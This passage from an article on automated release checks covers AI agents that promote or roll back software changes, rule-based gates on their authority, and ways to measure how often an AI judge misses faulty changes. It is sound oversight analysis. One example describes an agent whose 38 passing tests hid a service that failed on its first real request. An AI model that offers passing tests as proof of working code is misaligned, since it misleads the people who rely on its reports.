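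Early results show that the recommended limits could be 30% looser and still catch the same share of known regressions. Looser limits should mean fewer false alarms, but KL and colleagues don't report how many fewer. Service owners also don't yet see the recommendations in their normal work. Meta is extending its verdicts to include how badly a change broke a limit and on how many machines. A release system could then pause when a change narrowly breaks a limit on a few machines, and roll back immediately after a large failure.

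### Agents that promote and roll back

An AI agent can also make the release decision. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes an agent that reads a canary's measurements and logs, then chooses whether to promote the change, pause it, roll it back or reduce its traffic. The agent gives its reasons and a confidence score, and a separate program with fixed rules then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. For example, the program can allow a canary rollback if the agent's confidence is above 0.8, and it never allows a release with a known critical vulnerability.

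The agent gains authority in four tiers. At the first it only makes recommendations, and at the second it can act with a person's approval. At the third it can roll back canaries with up to 20% of traffic by itself. It can promote changes without approval only at the highest tier. This order makes sense for most changes, since a mistaken promotion can harm every customer, while a mistaken rollback usually causes some delay.

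Baqar and colleagues tested the design on a service that shows users a dashboard. In their results table, the share of changes that caused failures falls from 8.5% to 5.9%, but in the text it falls from 9.8% to 6.1%. They describe the results as anonymised or simulated, so the figures are weak evidence that such an agent would help a real company.

Roy's system merged more than 1,094 changes to real code across two projects in seven weeks. On the smaller project, a platform whose output the system checks against live data, it merged 366 changes in 17 days. Each merged change cost about $0.38. Roy reports that the system's own tests detected no regressions after any merge, but acknowledges that they could have missed some.

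Even if the tests were perfect, 366 clean changes would be compatible with a true regression rate of up to 0.8%, by the rule of three. At 21 or 22 merges a day, that rate would produce a regression about every six days. The tests also ran against simulated users and saved or live data, not a canary group of real customers. The project therefore shows that a small system can automate most checking, but it provides little evidence about automated rollouts.

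One of Roy's examples shows how little passing tests can mean. An agent built a service for running trading simulations and wrote 38 tests, which all passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. When somebody did, the service accepted the job and immediately failed because the agent had never connected the data it needed. Roy now has the agent write step-by-step instructions for a user, and gives only those instructions to a fresh, deliberately weak model. If that model can't get the promised result, the feature doesn't pass.

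### How anyone would notice a bad judge

If an AI judge stops too many good changes, the queue grows and somebody will probably notice, but promoting bad changes has no visible effect at first, and the team may take the smooth releases as a good sign.

A judge can have a high accuracy figure and still be bad at catching faulty changes. Baqar and colleagues would let an agent reach the highest tier after a 95% success rate over 100 deployments with no rule violations. If 1% of deployments are faulty, an agent that promoted every change without checking it would meet the 95% target more than 99.9% of the time. The team therefore needs to measure separately what share of faulty changes the judge stops.

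Checking random decisions is a slow way to learn this. Suppose the shop releases 60 changes a day, 1% are faulty, and the judge stops 90% of the faulty ones. A faulty change then gets through about once every 17 days. An engineer who carefully rechecked three promoted changes a day would come across one about once a year.

Planting known faults is much faster. The shop could replay measurements from 50 past releases known to be faulty, mixed with good ones, and see which the judge stops. If the judge stopped all 50, the shop could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of faults like those. The replay harms no customers, but it tests only how the judge interprets measurements, so it can't reveal faults that the measurements don't show.

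Roy did something similar on the smaller project by planting bad inputs among the real ones. Roy calls these canaries, but they are unrelated to canary releases. Some were obviously wrong, and others were true but out of date. For more than 70 rounds of work, the system caught only a third of the out-of-date ones. A panel of three AI models didn't help, because it caught zero to two per round and didn't improve.

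Roy then wrote fixed rules for the patterns the panel kept missing. The system caught every planted input of this kind for at least the next 40 rounds. This is good evidence that fixed rules are more consistent than AI judges at catching known problems. It is weaker evidence about new ones, since Roy wrote the rules after seeing what the system missed. The shop would have to keep adding new examples, ideally from someone who doesn't maintain the judge. It would also need to record the judge's verdict on every release, so that a customer's complaint months later can still count as a miss.
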